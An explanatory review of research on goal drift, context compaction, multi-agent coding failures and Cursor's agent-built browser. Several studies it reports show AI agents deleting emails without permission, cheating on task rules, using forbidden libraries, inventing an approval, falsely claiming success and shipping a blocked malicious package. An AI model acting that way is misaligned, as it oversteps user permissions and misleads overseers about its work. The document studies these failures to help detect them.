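In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, and let the model continue for ten more quarters.

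Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning drifted further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and after a longer history with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

Many of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks, even though their instructions also covered existing holdings. A coding agent that behaved this way would keep the woman's wording in new features but leave the old conversions to grams in place.

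An agent's history can also make it miss a change of instructions. Menon and colleagues replaced the assigned goal with its opposite after 15 quarters, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models generally switched. When someone edits a project's standing instructions, it is therefore a good idea to tell the agents already at work.

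The effect of an inherited history was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably after taking over from an agent under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a fund. Software projects leave much more room than either, but nobody can infer how often agents would drift in them from two simulations with 5 or 10 runs per condition.

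### What summaries leave out

The trading agents could still see their original instructions, but compaction can remove such instructions altogether. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how compaction affects agents working for hours on research papers, programs and the training of small models. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the timing made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored about 0.60 on the research papers with late compaction and 0.38 with the earliest.

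Agents could recover much of what the summaries left out by rereading their own files, but the rules of the task existed only in the conversation. Agents that had to rebuild a program received three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Once a rule was gone, later summaries had no source to restore it from.

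Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The GPT models compacted very often and so produced a larger share of the later summaries, which may explain part of the apparent rise in dropped rules. Lost rules did not explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that people gave in 44 real coding sessions, and found that the next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The woman's rule is mostly of the last kind, because it forbids the agents to change her text.

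An agent may still behave correctly after losing a rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that suggested emails for deletion. The user told it not to act until she gave permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue" and deleted emails in 30 sessions. It disobeyed in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had preserved the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37 per cent) where the summary had lost it.

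In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries preserved 17 per cent on average. No method preserved more than 28.6 per cent of 126 constraints from real software issues. Much of the gap between these results and the 81 per cent preserved in real sessions may come from the models, because most of the summarisers in this test were small and openly available. The planted instruction also appeared only once, at the beginning, and most of the summarisers preserved it more often when it came nearer the end.

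Rules can also lose their effect while they are still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Dente, Satriani and Papotti in which agents increasingly broke structural rules as the requirements for their code accumulated. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction can also force an agent to use time and tokens rediscovering what it had just learned, because the summary compresses recent findings along with everything else.

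### Extending one program many times

Drift can survive in the code even when each agent starts with an empty context. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems, with 196 steps in total, in which an agent repeatedly extends its own program. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic corrections and finally support for another three languages. At each step, the agent receives the new specification and its existing code, but nothing from earlier conversations.

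None of the 15 models passed all the hidden tests throughout a problem. GPT-5.5 did best, producing a fully correct program in 14.8 per cent of steps. It met all the new requirements in 28.1 per cent of steps, but in nearly half of those its program failed a test from an earlier step. Some of these failures may involve requirements that the agent had never met, rather than ones it met and later broke. Across the models, the share of programs that passed the basic tests for the current step fell from 64.6 per cent at the start to 35.5 per cent at the end.

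The design usually deteriorated too. Orlanski and colleagues gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion, the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths, increased in 77 per cent of runs. An "if" statement, for example, adds a path, and a developer changing such a function has many cases to keep in mind. Verbosity, the share of lines that duplicated other code or matched known wasteful patterns, increased in 75.5 per cent of runs, and duplication alone rose by 96 per cent.

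In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines. Seven options each had their own copy of almost the same code, although one shared function could have handled them all. Copies like these would make drift harder to reverse in the recipe app, because an agent that restored the woman's wording in one copy might miss the other six.

The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, while verbosity was 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the projects. Erosion also increased about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. This comparison of rates is rough because each of the agents' steps added a specified feature, whereas the researchers sampled the projects' changes at random from their histories.

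Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues. In EvoClaw, agents' code carries over through 98 milestones, and pass rates fall from 80 to 38 per cent. Both benchmarks test agents that build on their own work, so they don't show whether a second agent would repair the design or make it worse.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Several copies of a model can drift in the same direction or in different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these cases by running a model at least 30 times on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

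error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how far individual runs scatter around the average. For a software test that the model's code passes in a share p of runs, the formula becomes

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

If the code passes in 80 per cent of runs, 0.04 of the 0.20 error comes from bias and 0.16 from variance. If the code always fails, all of the error comes from bias.

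With Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among runs on the same software task, errors were also more scattered in those with more actions than usual, although average scores were similar. In tests with the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

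A high share from variance isn't necessarily a bad sign. For a single test, this share equals the pass rate, so a model that almost always succeeds will have a high share. Hägele and colleagues compared separate runs and never required copies to fit their work together, but we can calculate the consequences for a team. Suppose three copies each write a way of saving recipes, and each has a 20 per cent chance of breaking the woman's rule.

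| How the copies err | All follow the rule | All break it | Some follow it and some don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 51% | 1% | 48% |

Each copy is equally reliable in both rows. When the copies err together, one project in five makes the wrong choice throughout, and a single correction may fix it. When they err independently, nearly half the projects store some recipes as she typed them and others in grams, so the copies don't share a design even though each usually makes the right choice.

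If one copy decides and the others follow it, the team moves from the second row to the first. Having several copies vote can also improve the decision. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but left bias unchanged. Agents can't average actions they have already taken, so copies have to vote on a design before anyone writes the code.

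### Reminders, fresh starts and written notes

Forceful instructions prevented some kinds of drift. Arike and colleagues told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, which nearly eliminated drift under pressure, but similar wording did not prevent drift after a temporary goal. In Menon and colleagues' study, a more explicit statement about existing stocks helped GPT-5-mini considerably but made little difference to most other models.

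When the user repeated her instruction about the emails after compaction, the share of sessions with unauthorised deletions also fell, from 30 to 13 per cent. Wang and colleagues then had a small model read each of the user's messages, copy any lasting instructions into a list and attach the list to the summary. The list preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the planted instructions. On two-choice questions that tested obedience, correct answers rose from about 54 per cent, not much better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 per cent. But the small model read only the user's messages, so it would miss any rule the agents agreed among themselves.

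Saving the full history was less useful. Salle and colleagues kept it in a file that the agent could consult after compaction, but no model's score rose beyond the margin of error. On the research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measure the finished work, not whether the agent obeyed its rules, so the file may still have preserved some rules. But an agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to search for it, whereas a short list is always in view.

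The evidence on fresh starts is harder to interpret. Every step in *SlopCodeBench* began with a new context, and the code still deteriorated. But Orlanski and colleagues had no comparison group that kept its conversation history, so fresh starts may have slowed the decline without stopping it.

They did test two kinds of instruction. One listed wasteful habits to avoid and the other required a written plan before any code.

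| Instructions for GPT-5.5 | Fully correct steps | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Avoid listed bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Write a plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both made the code cleaner but correct less often. In most cases they improved the first version without slowing the later decline. GPT-5.4 was an exception when given the list of bad habits, as its code became cleaner from the first step to the last.

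### What single agents can tell us about teams

The handover in the trading simulation is the closest of these experiments to teamwork, but the second agent continued from the first one's complete history. A new member of a coding team usually receives code, notes and a short assignment instead. It would see fewer examples of the earlier agent's behaviour, so it might recover more easily. But it might equally mistake the gram conversions for the intended design, since it never saw the woman's rule.

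Losses in compaction should carry over to teams more directly, because each agent has its own context window. In the real coding sessions, an instruction about what to leave alone had a 63 per cent chance of being kept. If three agents each have that chance independently, all three keep the instruction only 25 per cent of the time. Loading the same short file of rules into every agent's context after each compaction would avoid most of this loss.

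Teams may also drift less than a single agent in some respects. When the work is divided, each agent has less to read, so its context is compacted less often, and an agent that still has the rule may notice a teammate breaking it. That agent might not speak up, however, and the teammate might not listen, since agents in CooperBench often ignored what their partners had told them. An experiment could test this by giving a whole team one rule, removing it from one agent's context midway, and counting how often the others restore the rule and how often they copy the violation.

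## Records of failed runs and of public pull requests

The owner of a real project usually has only a record of the agents' messages, the commands they ran and the changes they made. By reading many such records, researchers can find out which failures occur and how often they occur in a sample, but they can seldom isolate a cause. Suppose 60 of 100 failed recipe apps store quantities in two formats. If 60 of 100 successful ones do too, the mismatch probably didn't ruin the failed ones, but a researcher who read only the failures wouldn't know that. An experiment can give good evidence of a cause, for example when a researcher removes a rule from one agent's context and the work then goes wrong.

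### Fourteen failures in 1,642 runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a classification called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six experts read 150 records from five systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without a list prepared in advance. They arrived at 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- **System design:** agents disobey the task or their role, repeat finished steps, lose the conversation's history or don't know when to stop.
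- **Misalignment between agents:** agents restart a conversation, fail to ask about something unclear, wander from the task, withhold information, ignore a partner or act against their own reasoning.
- **Verification:** agents stop too early, check too little or check wrongly.

Three experts then labelled 15 records independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for luck:

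κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because most failures are absent from most runs, so two annotators who usually answer "absent" will often agree by chance. The three experts had also settled their disagreements together. Human agreement on two further systems was 0.79.

OpenAI's model o1 labelled all 1,642 records from seven systems. In a test, 94 per cent of its labels matched the experts', but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. It missed 23 per cent of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm.

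The shares of the three groups depend on which version of the paper one reads.

| Where the shares appear | Records | System design | Between agents | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second version | Over 200 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% |
| Third version (October 2025), main result | 1,642 | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |
| Third version, diagram of the method | Not stated | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |

The diagram's figures probably come from an earlier stage of the work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the older shares in the first row. Agent Communications Vault's reading notes, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, link those shares to the second version.

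These figures must be shares of all the failures labelled, not of runs, because a run can contain several failures and the shares add up to 100 per cent. The two largest categories in the middle group are actions that contradict an agent's own reasoning (13.2 per cent of all failures) and wandering from the task (7.4 per cent). Both can happen to an agent working alone, so the group does not consist mainly of trouble between agents. The other four categories add up to about 12 per cent, and withheld information accounts for only 0.85 per cent.

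Rare failures are also the hardest to count with an automatic labeller. If a failure occurred in 1 per cent of the 1,642 runs, o1, at its average detection rate, would find about 13 of the 16 cases. If it also wrongly reported the failure in 1 per cent of the other runs, it would add 16 false cases, and more than half of its reports would be wrong.

The systems in MAST were older and simpler than today's teams of coding agents. Most runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or earlier and smaller models. About half the runs involved programming, mostly in ChatDev and MetaGPT, where agents play roles such as programmer and tester in a simulated software company and largely take turns. MAST therefore contains little evidence about agents that write code in parallel and merge it.

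The mix of failures also varies by system. On the same programming tasks with GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many in verification. To learn about causes, Cemri and colleagues had to change the system. They reported that ChatDev's success improved by 9.4 per cent when they clarified the agents' roles, and by up to 15.6 per cent when they added a check against the task's overall goal. The model stayed the same, so at least some of ChatDev's failures came from how its designers had arranged the work.

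### Errors in runs that succeeded

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open-weight models debate questions about subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. From 7,300 attempts, they took the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, and used them to build a classification with six main categories. They then examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer, none of them about programming, and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent.

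| Error found in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Poor handling of agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Failure to correct an error | 37% | 94% |
| Agents keep a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents in successful debates reasoned badly just as often, but they recovered more often. Part of this contrast is true by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to correct something. The labelling may also have widened the contrast. Pitre and colleagues describe hiding the outcome from the labelling model only for the successful debates, and a model told that a debate failed may be more likely to report a missed correction.

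The labels seem fairly sound. Three people examined each of 200 failed debates and first described the errors in their own words. A specific label existed for 93.4 per cent of those errors. The automatic labels matched the final human ones with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers also compared debates that differed in only one respect. On two sets of questions that required several facts, access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, while increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no reliable difference. Teams made up of one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but failed more often to correct errors, as one would expect if copies of a model share blind spots. However, debaters exchange answers to a question and don't have to make separate pieces of code fit together.

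*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to newer models working as investigators rather than programmers. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash checked something incorrectly in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. They repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones, so repetition, which MAST counts as a failure, hardly distinguishes the two. The paper also prints shares for its own runs that match MAST's to the decimal. These were probably copied, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

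### Teams whose members hold private information

Unlike the debaters, who saw each other's answers, the agents in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) each had private documents and tools and could share them only by message. They worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests. The paper covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, using 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Legal work accounted for 224 scenarios and software for only 46. In one software scenario, one agent had to check a program for security and another had to ship it.

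The resulting list has 20 failures in four categories: finding and using partners, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and conduct. Many agents here never asked others for information, so they went wrong earlier than the agents in the debates, who mostly erred in weighing what others had told them. A directory listed every agent, but the lead agent usually wrote to a colleague only if the task named the documents that colleague held. In one run, the lead reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided", although another agent in the directory had it.

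Agents that did ask tended to believe the answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a partner's factual claim, though some repeated calculations or compared a claim with documents they already had. In one scenario, only one agent had web access. When its program blocked two calls to its usual tool, the agent told its partners that it had no access, without trying the command line. Another model in the same position used the command line and found the answer.

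In CooperBench, by contrast, agents often ignored true statements that they could hardly check. Some of these agents could have checked and didn't. In both cases, a team may need the habit of settling important claims by looking at the code or source behind them.

The researchers relied on automatic tags, with human checks of the most important ones, so "no run" means none that they detected. They also ran each model mostly in its own developer's program, so they could not fully separate the model's effects from the program's. They therefore claim to show which failures occur, but not how often.

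### Whether agents track what their partners know

An agent may fail to ask or explain because it has no accurate picture of what its partner knows. Cemri and colleagues suggest this explanation for a run in which a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had displayed the app's documentation, which specified a phone number as the username. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were incorrect. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing.

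Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to turn such cases into a test. They looked through MAST records labelled as misalignment between agents for cases where one agent acted without taking into account a partner's identifiable knowledge, beliefs or intentions. The record also had to show what the agent should have done instead and allow a reasonably clear question and answer about the partner. In a trial on 18 records, two annotators agreed on 17.

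The researchers first set aside 258 records of maths problems, in which one of the two "agents" only executed code and had no knowledge to track. Of the 242 records they then classified, 39 (16 per cent) met all the conditions, 21 were ambiguous, 146 could not be converted, and 36 lacked a suitable partner.

One accepted case involved cron, a tool that runs programs at set times. A coding agent wrote a time in hours and minutes, such as 09:30, in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23. The testing agent tested the schedule without checking the format. In the recipe app, the interface and screen agents made the same kind of mistake with quantities.

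The 16 per cent figure covers only clear cases and is not an estimate of how often agents misjudge their partners. The count depended heavily on how readable the records were. The 53 records of MetaGPT with GPT-4o yielded 28 of the 39 cases, while the 86 records of MetaGPT with CodeLlama yielded none. Many of the unusable records contained little but repeated prompts and loops.

Ishfaq and Melo also trained a small model on the cases, but its weights barely changed. The trained and untrained versions passed the same 2 of 28 test questions, and the researchers say the result is no evidence about training. They cite earlier tests in which models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of questions about a shared environment but fewer than 40 per cent of those about a partner's knowledge. In other work they cite, leading models could state what a partner believed but scored zero on the hardest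 tasks that required acting on it. Those tests used games and simulated households, so it is unclear how well current coding agents track what a teammate has read or decided.

### Signs of failure in a software project

The table lists cases from these studies, plus the price cache from an earlier experiment, to help a project's owner recognise failures so that she can classify them. The suggested checks are judgements based on the cases, since none of the classification studies measured how many failures they would catch.

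| Failure | What the agents did | Visible sign | Test or review that would reveal it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | An agent could see that a login needed a phone number but reported only that the login had failed | The same command keeps failing although the documentation explains why | Compare the agent's messages with the pages it opened | Cemri and colleagues |
| Wrong format between parts | A coding agent wrote hours and minutes where cron needs a whole hour | The code contains a value that the receiving program rejects | Pass the real output of one part to the next | Ishfaq and Melo |
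| Ignored requirement | Agents gave a word game a fixed word list, which the request had ruled out | The forbidden list is in the code | Have a reviewer compare the code with the original request | Cemri and colleagues |
| Shallow check | Agents approved a chess program that compiled but had errors when it ran | The record shows that nobody played a game | Play known games and try illegal moves | Cemri and colleagues |
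| Partner never asked | A lead called a document missing when another agent had it | "Not provided" appears in the result, but no message went to the holder | Check the statement against a list of who holds what | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
| Finished too early | A lead submitted its work before a partner had replied | A question is still open when the lead finishes | Have the software list open questions before it accepts the work | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
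| False claim accepted | An agent wrongly said it had no web access, and its partners stopped trying | The claim rests on one tool that failed | Try again with a different tool | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
| Warning without effect | A security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, and a release agent shipped it | A release follows a message containing "BLOCK" | Attempt a release with a blocked package and see whether the software refuses it | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
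| Invented approval | An agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval | The message has no matching file or log entry | Compare reports of finished work with the log | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
| Semantic conflict | One agent stored prices temporarily while another changed them in the database | Git shows nothing, because the changes merge cleanly | Run identical tests on both versions and on the merged code | Xia and colleagues |

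Most of these signs appear only when someone compares two records, such as a message and a log. An owner who reads only the final report would miss them, because the agent that writes the report may have accepted the false claim or invented the approval. She therefore needs to keep the logs, including those of failed commands.

Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents, though told to be thorough, checked only whether the code compiled or still contained "to do" comments. A better instruction names the evidence required, such as the output of ten chess games. Even then, a sign of trouble is only a reason to investigate, because it doesn't establish the cause. If a command fails five times, a partner may have withheld information, or a website may be down.

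### Merge conflicts in public pull requests

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) started from a collection of 932,791 public pull requests that five kinds of coding agent had submitted to GitHub projects. They kept the 142,652 that were still open or had been closed without merging. They could recover the code and have Git attempt the merge for 107,026 of these, spread over tens of thousands of projects.

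They counted a conflict whenever Git could not merge the proposed changes into the target branch. This happened in 29,609 cases, or 27.7 per cent. The median conflict affected two files, but some very large ones raised the average to 4.4 files and 540 lines.

The conflict rate ranged from 15 per cent for GitHub Copilot to 20 for Cursor, 23 for Devin, 26 for Claude Code and 32 for OpenAI Codex. Codex contributed 69 per cent of the sample, so the overall figure mostly reflects its pull requests. People may give Codex different work or leave its pull requests waiting longer, so its higher rate doesn't show that it coordinates worse. Conflicts were also more common in larger pull requests, rising from 9.9 per cent in the group with the smallest changes, typically two lines, to nearly 30 per cent in the group that typically changed 25 lines. The rate levelled off at 32 to 33 per cent beyond about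 46 lines.

An agent's change may conflict with newer code in the receiving branch that came from a person, another agent or an earlier session of the same agent. For open pull requests, Ogenrwot and Businge used the current state of that branch, so a change that had no conflicts when the agent wrote it may count as a conflict after waiting three months for review.

Excluding merged pull requests has an even larger effect, because they made up about 85 per cent of the original collection. If none of them had ever conflicted, the conflict rate for all pull requests would be about 4 per cent. But developers may have resolved conflicts in many of them before merging, and Git doesn't preserve the state in which those conflicts existed. The share of all pull requests that conflicted at some point could therefore be anywhere from about 4 per cent to well above 27.7 per cent.

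There is no comparable figure for pull requests written by people. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add human pull requests from the same projects. For now, they cite a study of 2,731 Java projects by Ghiotto and colleagues, which found that nearly 20 per cent of merges needed manual work. Developers had carried out those merges, whereas the agents' pull requests had not been merged, so the two percentages aren't evidence that agents' changes conflict more often. They also cite Watanabe and colleagues, who attribute just over 1.1 per cent of rejections of agents' pull requests to merge conflicts. A conflict may often be a sign that people had lost interest in a proposal rather than the reason they rejected it.

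### Conflicts that leave no mark

*AgenticFlict* would count both the recipe app, with its 200200 grams of flour, and the price cache as clean merges. Ogenrwot and Businge acknowledge that their method can't detect such errors, so nobody knows how many of the 75,924 pull requests they labelled clean would have broken something.

To find out whether two merged changes were incompatible, researchers would have to rebuild each project as it was at the time and compare test results before and after the merge, as Xia and colleagues did. Many old projects no longer build, and a project's tests may never use the two changed parts together. Researchers could also look at later bug fixes, but they can rarely tell from a note such as "fix shopping list" whether one change was wrong or two were incompatible.

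Other failures never reach a public record. Cemri and colleagues measured a 60 per cent success rate for the commercial agent Manus on their programming tasks, but could not classify its failures because they had no full record of its runs. Companies also keep most of their code private. Even in an open project, a team of agents can resolve its conflicts on one developer's computer and publish a single pull request that looks like one agent's work and shows no trace of the conflicts.

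## Case reports of large projects built by agent teams

Developers who run their own teams of agents have every message and discarded change, so they can see the conflicts that public pull requests leave out. Several have published reports of projects far larger than those in most of the experiments. These reports are the best source for how the agents worked. Outside tests are better evidence of the software's quality, because most of the writers work for companies that sell the models or tools used.

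### Cursor's browser project

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began building a web browser with agents in November 2025 as a side project. A browser must turn a page's text into a layout, apply its styles and run its programs, which requires many separately written parts to work together. Lin first asked one agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, to plan a browser engine, and repeatedly told it to keep going. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the whole and often announced success long before it had finished. He then tried four kinds of team.

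| Arrangement | How it worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Each agent claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and none took on the hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner wrote a full plan, the executor handed out tasks, and the judge decided whether to go round again | The slowest worker held up everyone, and the plan could not adapt |
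| One continuous executor | A single agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code and merged it | It paused at random, did the work itself and declared the project finished too early |
| Planners and sub-planners | Planners divide the work and workers carry it out | Lin kept this design |

Much of the trouble with equal agents came from the locks. Agents held them too long, failed to release them or edited the shared file without one. Lin replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes. Equal agents can make progress without a planner, as the 1,024 agents in *Agensh* did with a newer model and a shared log.

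In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. If its job is too large, it creates sub-planners, each responsible for one part, and these can create planners of their own. Each worker carries out a single task on its own copy of the code and never contacts other workers. When a worker finishes, its planner receives a report of what it did, including any concerns, discoveries and departures from the task, and can then change its plan.

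The workers don't have a shared plan under the conditions set out at the beginning. They don't know about the wider project or each other's tasks, so the common design exists only in the planners' contexts and in the code. Brooks wanted implementers to have a complete specification, but Lin's workers get only a task and a copy of the code.

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, Lin says the system peaked at about 2,000 agents, with some 300 on each machine. The longest run lasted about a week, during which he could stop the agents but not redirect them. He also says that most commits (saved sets of changes) caused no merge conflict, because the planners handed out tasks that rarely overlapped.

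### Whether the browser worked

Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026 with a video and the source code but no build instructions. Two days later, the pseudonymous engineer embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the previous 100 commits compiled cleanly either, and embedding-shapes concluded that the browser had apparently never built.

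The check goes back only 100 commits, which isn't far enough to support that conclusion. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits cover about six minutes. Even if the agents had spread the project's nearly 30,000 commits evenly over three weeks, 100 of them would cover less than two hours.

Lin had allowed such errors deliberately. When he required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Once he allowed small errors, other agents usually fixed them soon afterwards, and he reports that the number of errors stayed low and steady. He suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it as a separate version for release.

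*Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Lin describing the agents' code as "like 99% compilable". A Rust program with even one compile error doesn't run, so the person who asked for a browser can't open it until somebody fixes the remaining errors. The figure is still useful to a developer because it describes how little repair the code needed.

Cursor added build instructions, and by 19 January Willison had the browser running on his own computer. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. In the later interview, Lin showed Wikipedia and CNN, which loaded slowly but were usable. JavaScript did not run, because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the JavaScript support.

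The browser worked as a demonstration, but Cursor had not meant it for everyday use. Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

### How much of it was new and how well it was built

Cursor said the browser had more than one million lines of code, while other reports put it above three million. Buntz explains that the repository contains 3.16 million lines of Rust if one includes third-party code, test material and the agents' notes.

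The agents also used existing libraries, although Lin had told them to build the browser from scratch. They copied in Taffy, which calculates the positions of elements for two common kinds of page layout, and kept modifying it. Another agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, rather than wait for the one it knew other agents were writing. Lin takes the blame for this because he never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. In a later run he listed the forbidden libraries, and he reports that this solved the problem.

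Nobody seems to have measured the browser's conceptual integrity directly, but an analysis of its structure comes close. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, putting it in the worst 5 per cent of systems the company sees. A change would take about four times as long as in a four-star program. The browser scored 2.1 for architecture because its components depend closely on each other, so a change in one may have side effects elsewhere.

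The company sells the tool that produced these ratings. It also gives the size of the codebase as over 3 million lines, so the ratings may cover some code that the agents did not write. But Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, reached a similar judgement without that tool. He called the code "a tangle of spaghetti", according to Buntz. Terzian thinks people should set the patterns at every level and let agents add features that follow them.

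Lin's own account supports part of this criticism. The first version did not run JavaScript, and its architecture could not be extended into a full browser. In a later run, the agents split the program into many separate packages. This badly broke the code, but within a few days they were making progress towards getting it working again. Agents can apparently repair a poor structure if someone tells them to, though Lin gives no measurements of the code before and after.

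The project also prompted an informal comparison. In late January, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent and produced a basic browser of 20,000 lines, with no third-party Rust libraries. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that its code was fairly readable and that it rendered his blog almost correctly, with one image missing. The smaller browser attempted much less, and an experienced engineer guided the agent, so the comparison doesn't show that one agent is better than 2,000. But a screenshot of a legible page is weak evidence for the value of a large team, since one agent could produce that too.

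### Remedies for two designs in one program

In July 2026, Cursor published an account of a second system and a different test, in which agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the faults Lin had found in the meantime.

Split-brain design is Lin's term for a fault in which two planners who don't know about each other build the same concept in different ways. In the recipe app, one planner might handle recipes and another shopping lists, and each might define its own format for quantities. To prevent this, Lin instructed planners to make design decisions themselves rather than leave them to the agents below, and to ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. The planner above both branches would then choose a format before dividing the work.

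This requires the planner to recognise the question in advance, so it doesn't help with the unstated decisions that Yan described.

Planners who do know about each other can also disagree, and may keep reversing each other's changes. For this Lin uses design documents that the code refers to. In the recipe app, it might work like this:

1. The recipe planner writes in a design document that quantities are numbers.
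2. Any code that relies on this decision contains a reference to the document, and the compiler checks the reference.
3. The shopping-list planner has not read the document and records elsewhere that quantities are text.
4. A reconciling agent finds the contradiction and merges the two documents, keeping numbers.
5. The references lead to the code that relied on text, so that agents can change it.

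The method puts the disagreement into words before anyone merges code, which a merging tool cannot do. But the compiler can check only that the reference is valid. If a function refers to the right document but returns "200" as text, a type checker or a test has to catch the mistake.

Lin changed his mind about who should resolve ordinary merge conflicts. In his January post on the browser, he reported that an agent responsible for integrating everyone's work had become a bottleneck, and that workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July he thought workers did this badly, because they either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. The new system gives each conflict to an agent that wrote neither change. Unlike the earlier integrator, this agent doesn't have to approve work that causes no conflict, so a queue is less likely to form.

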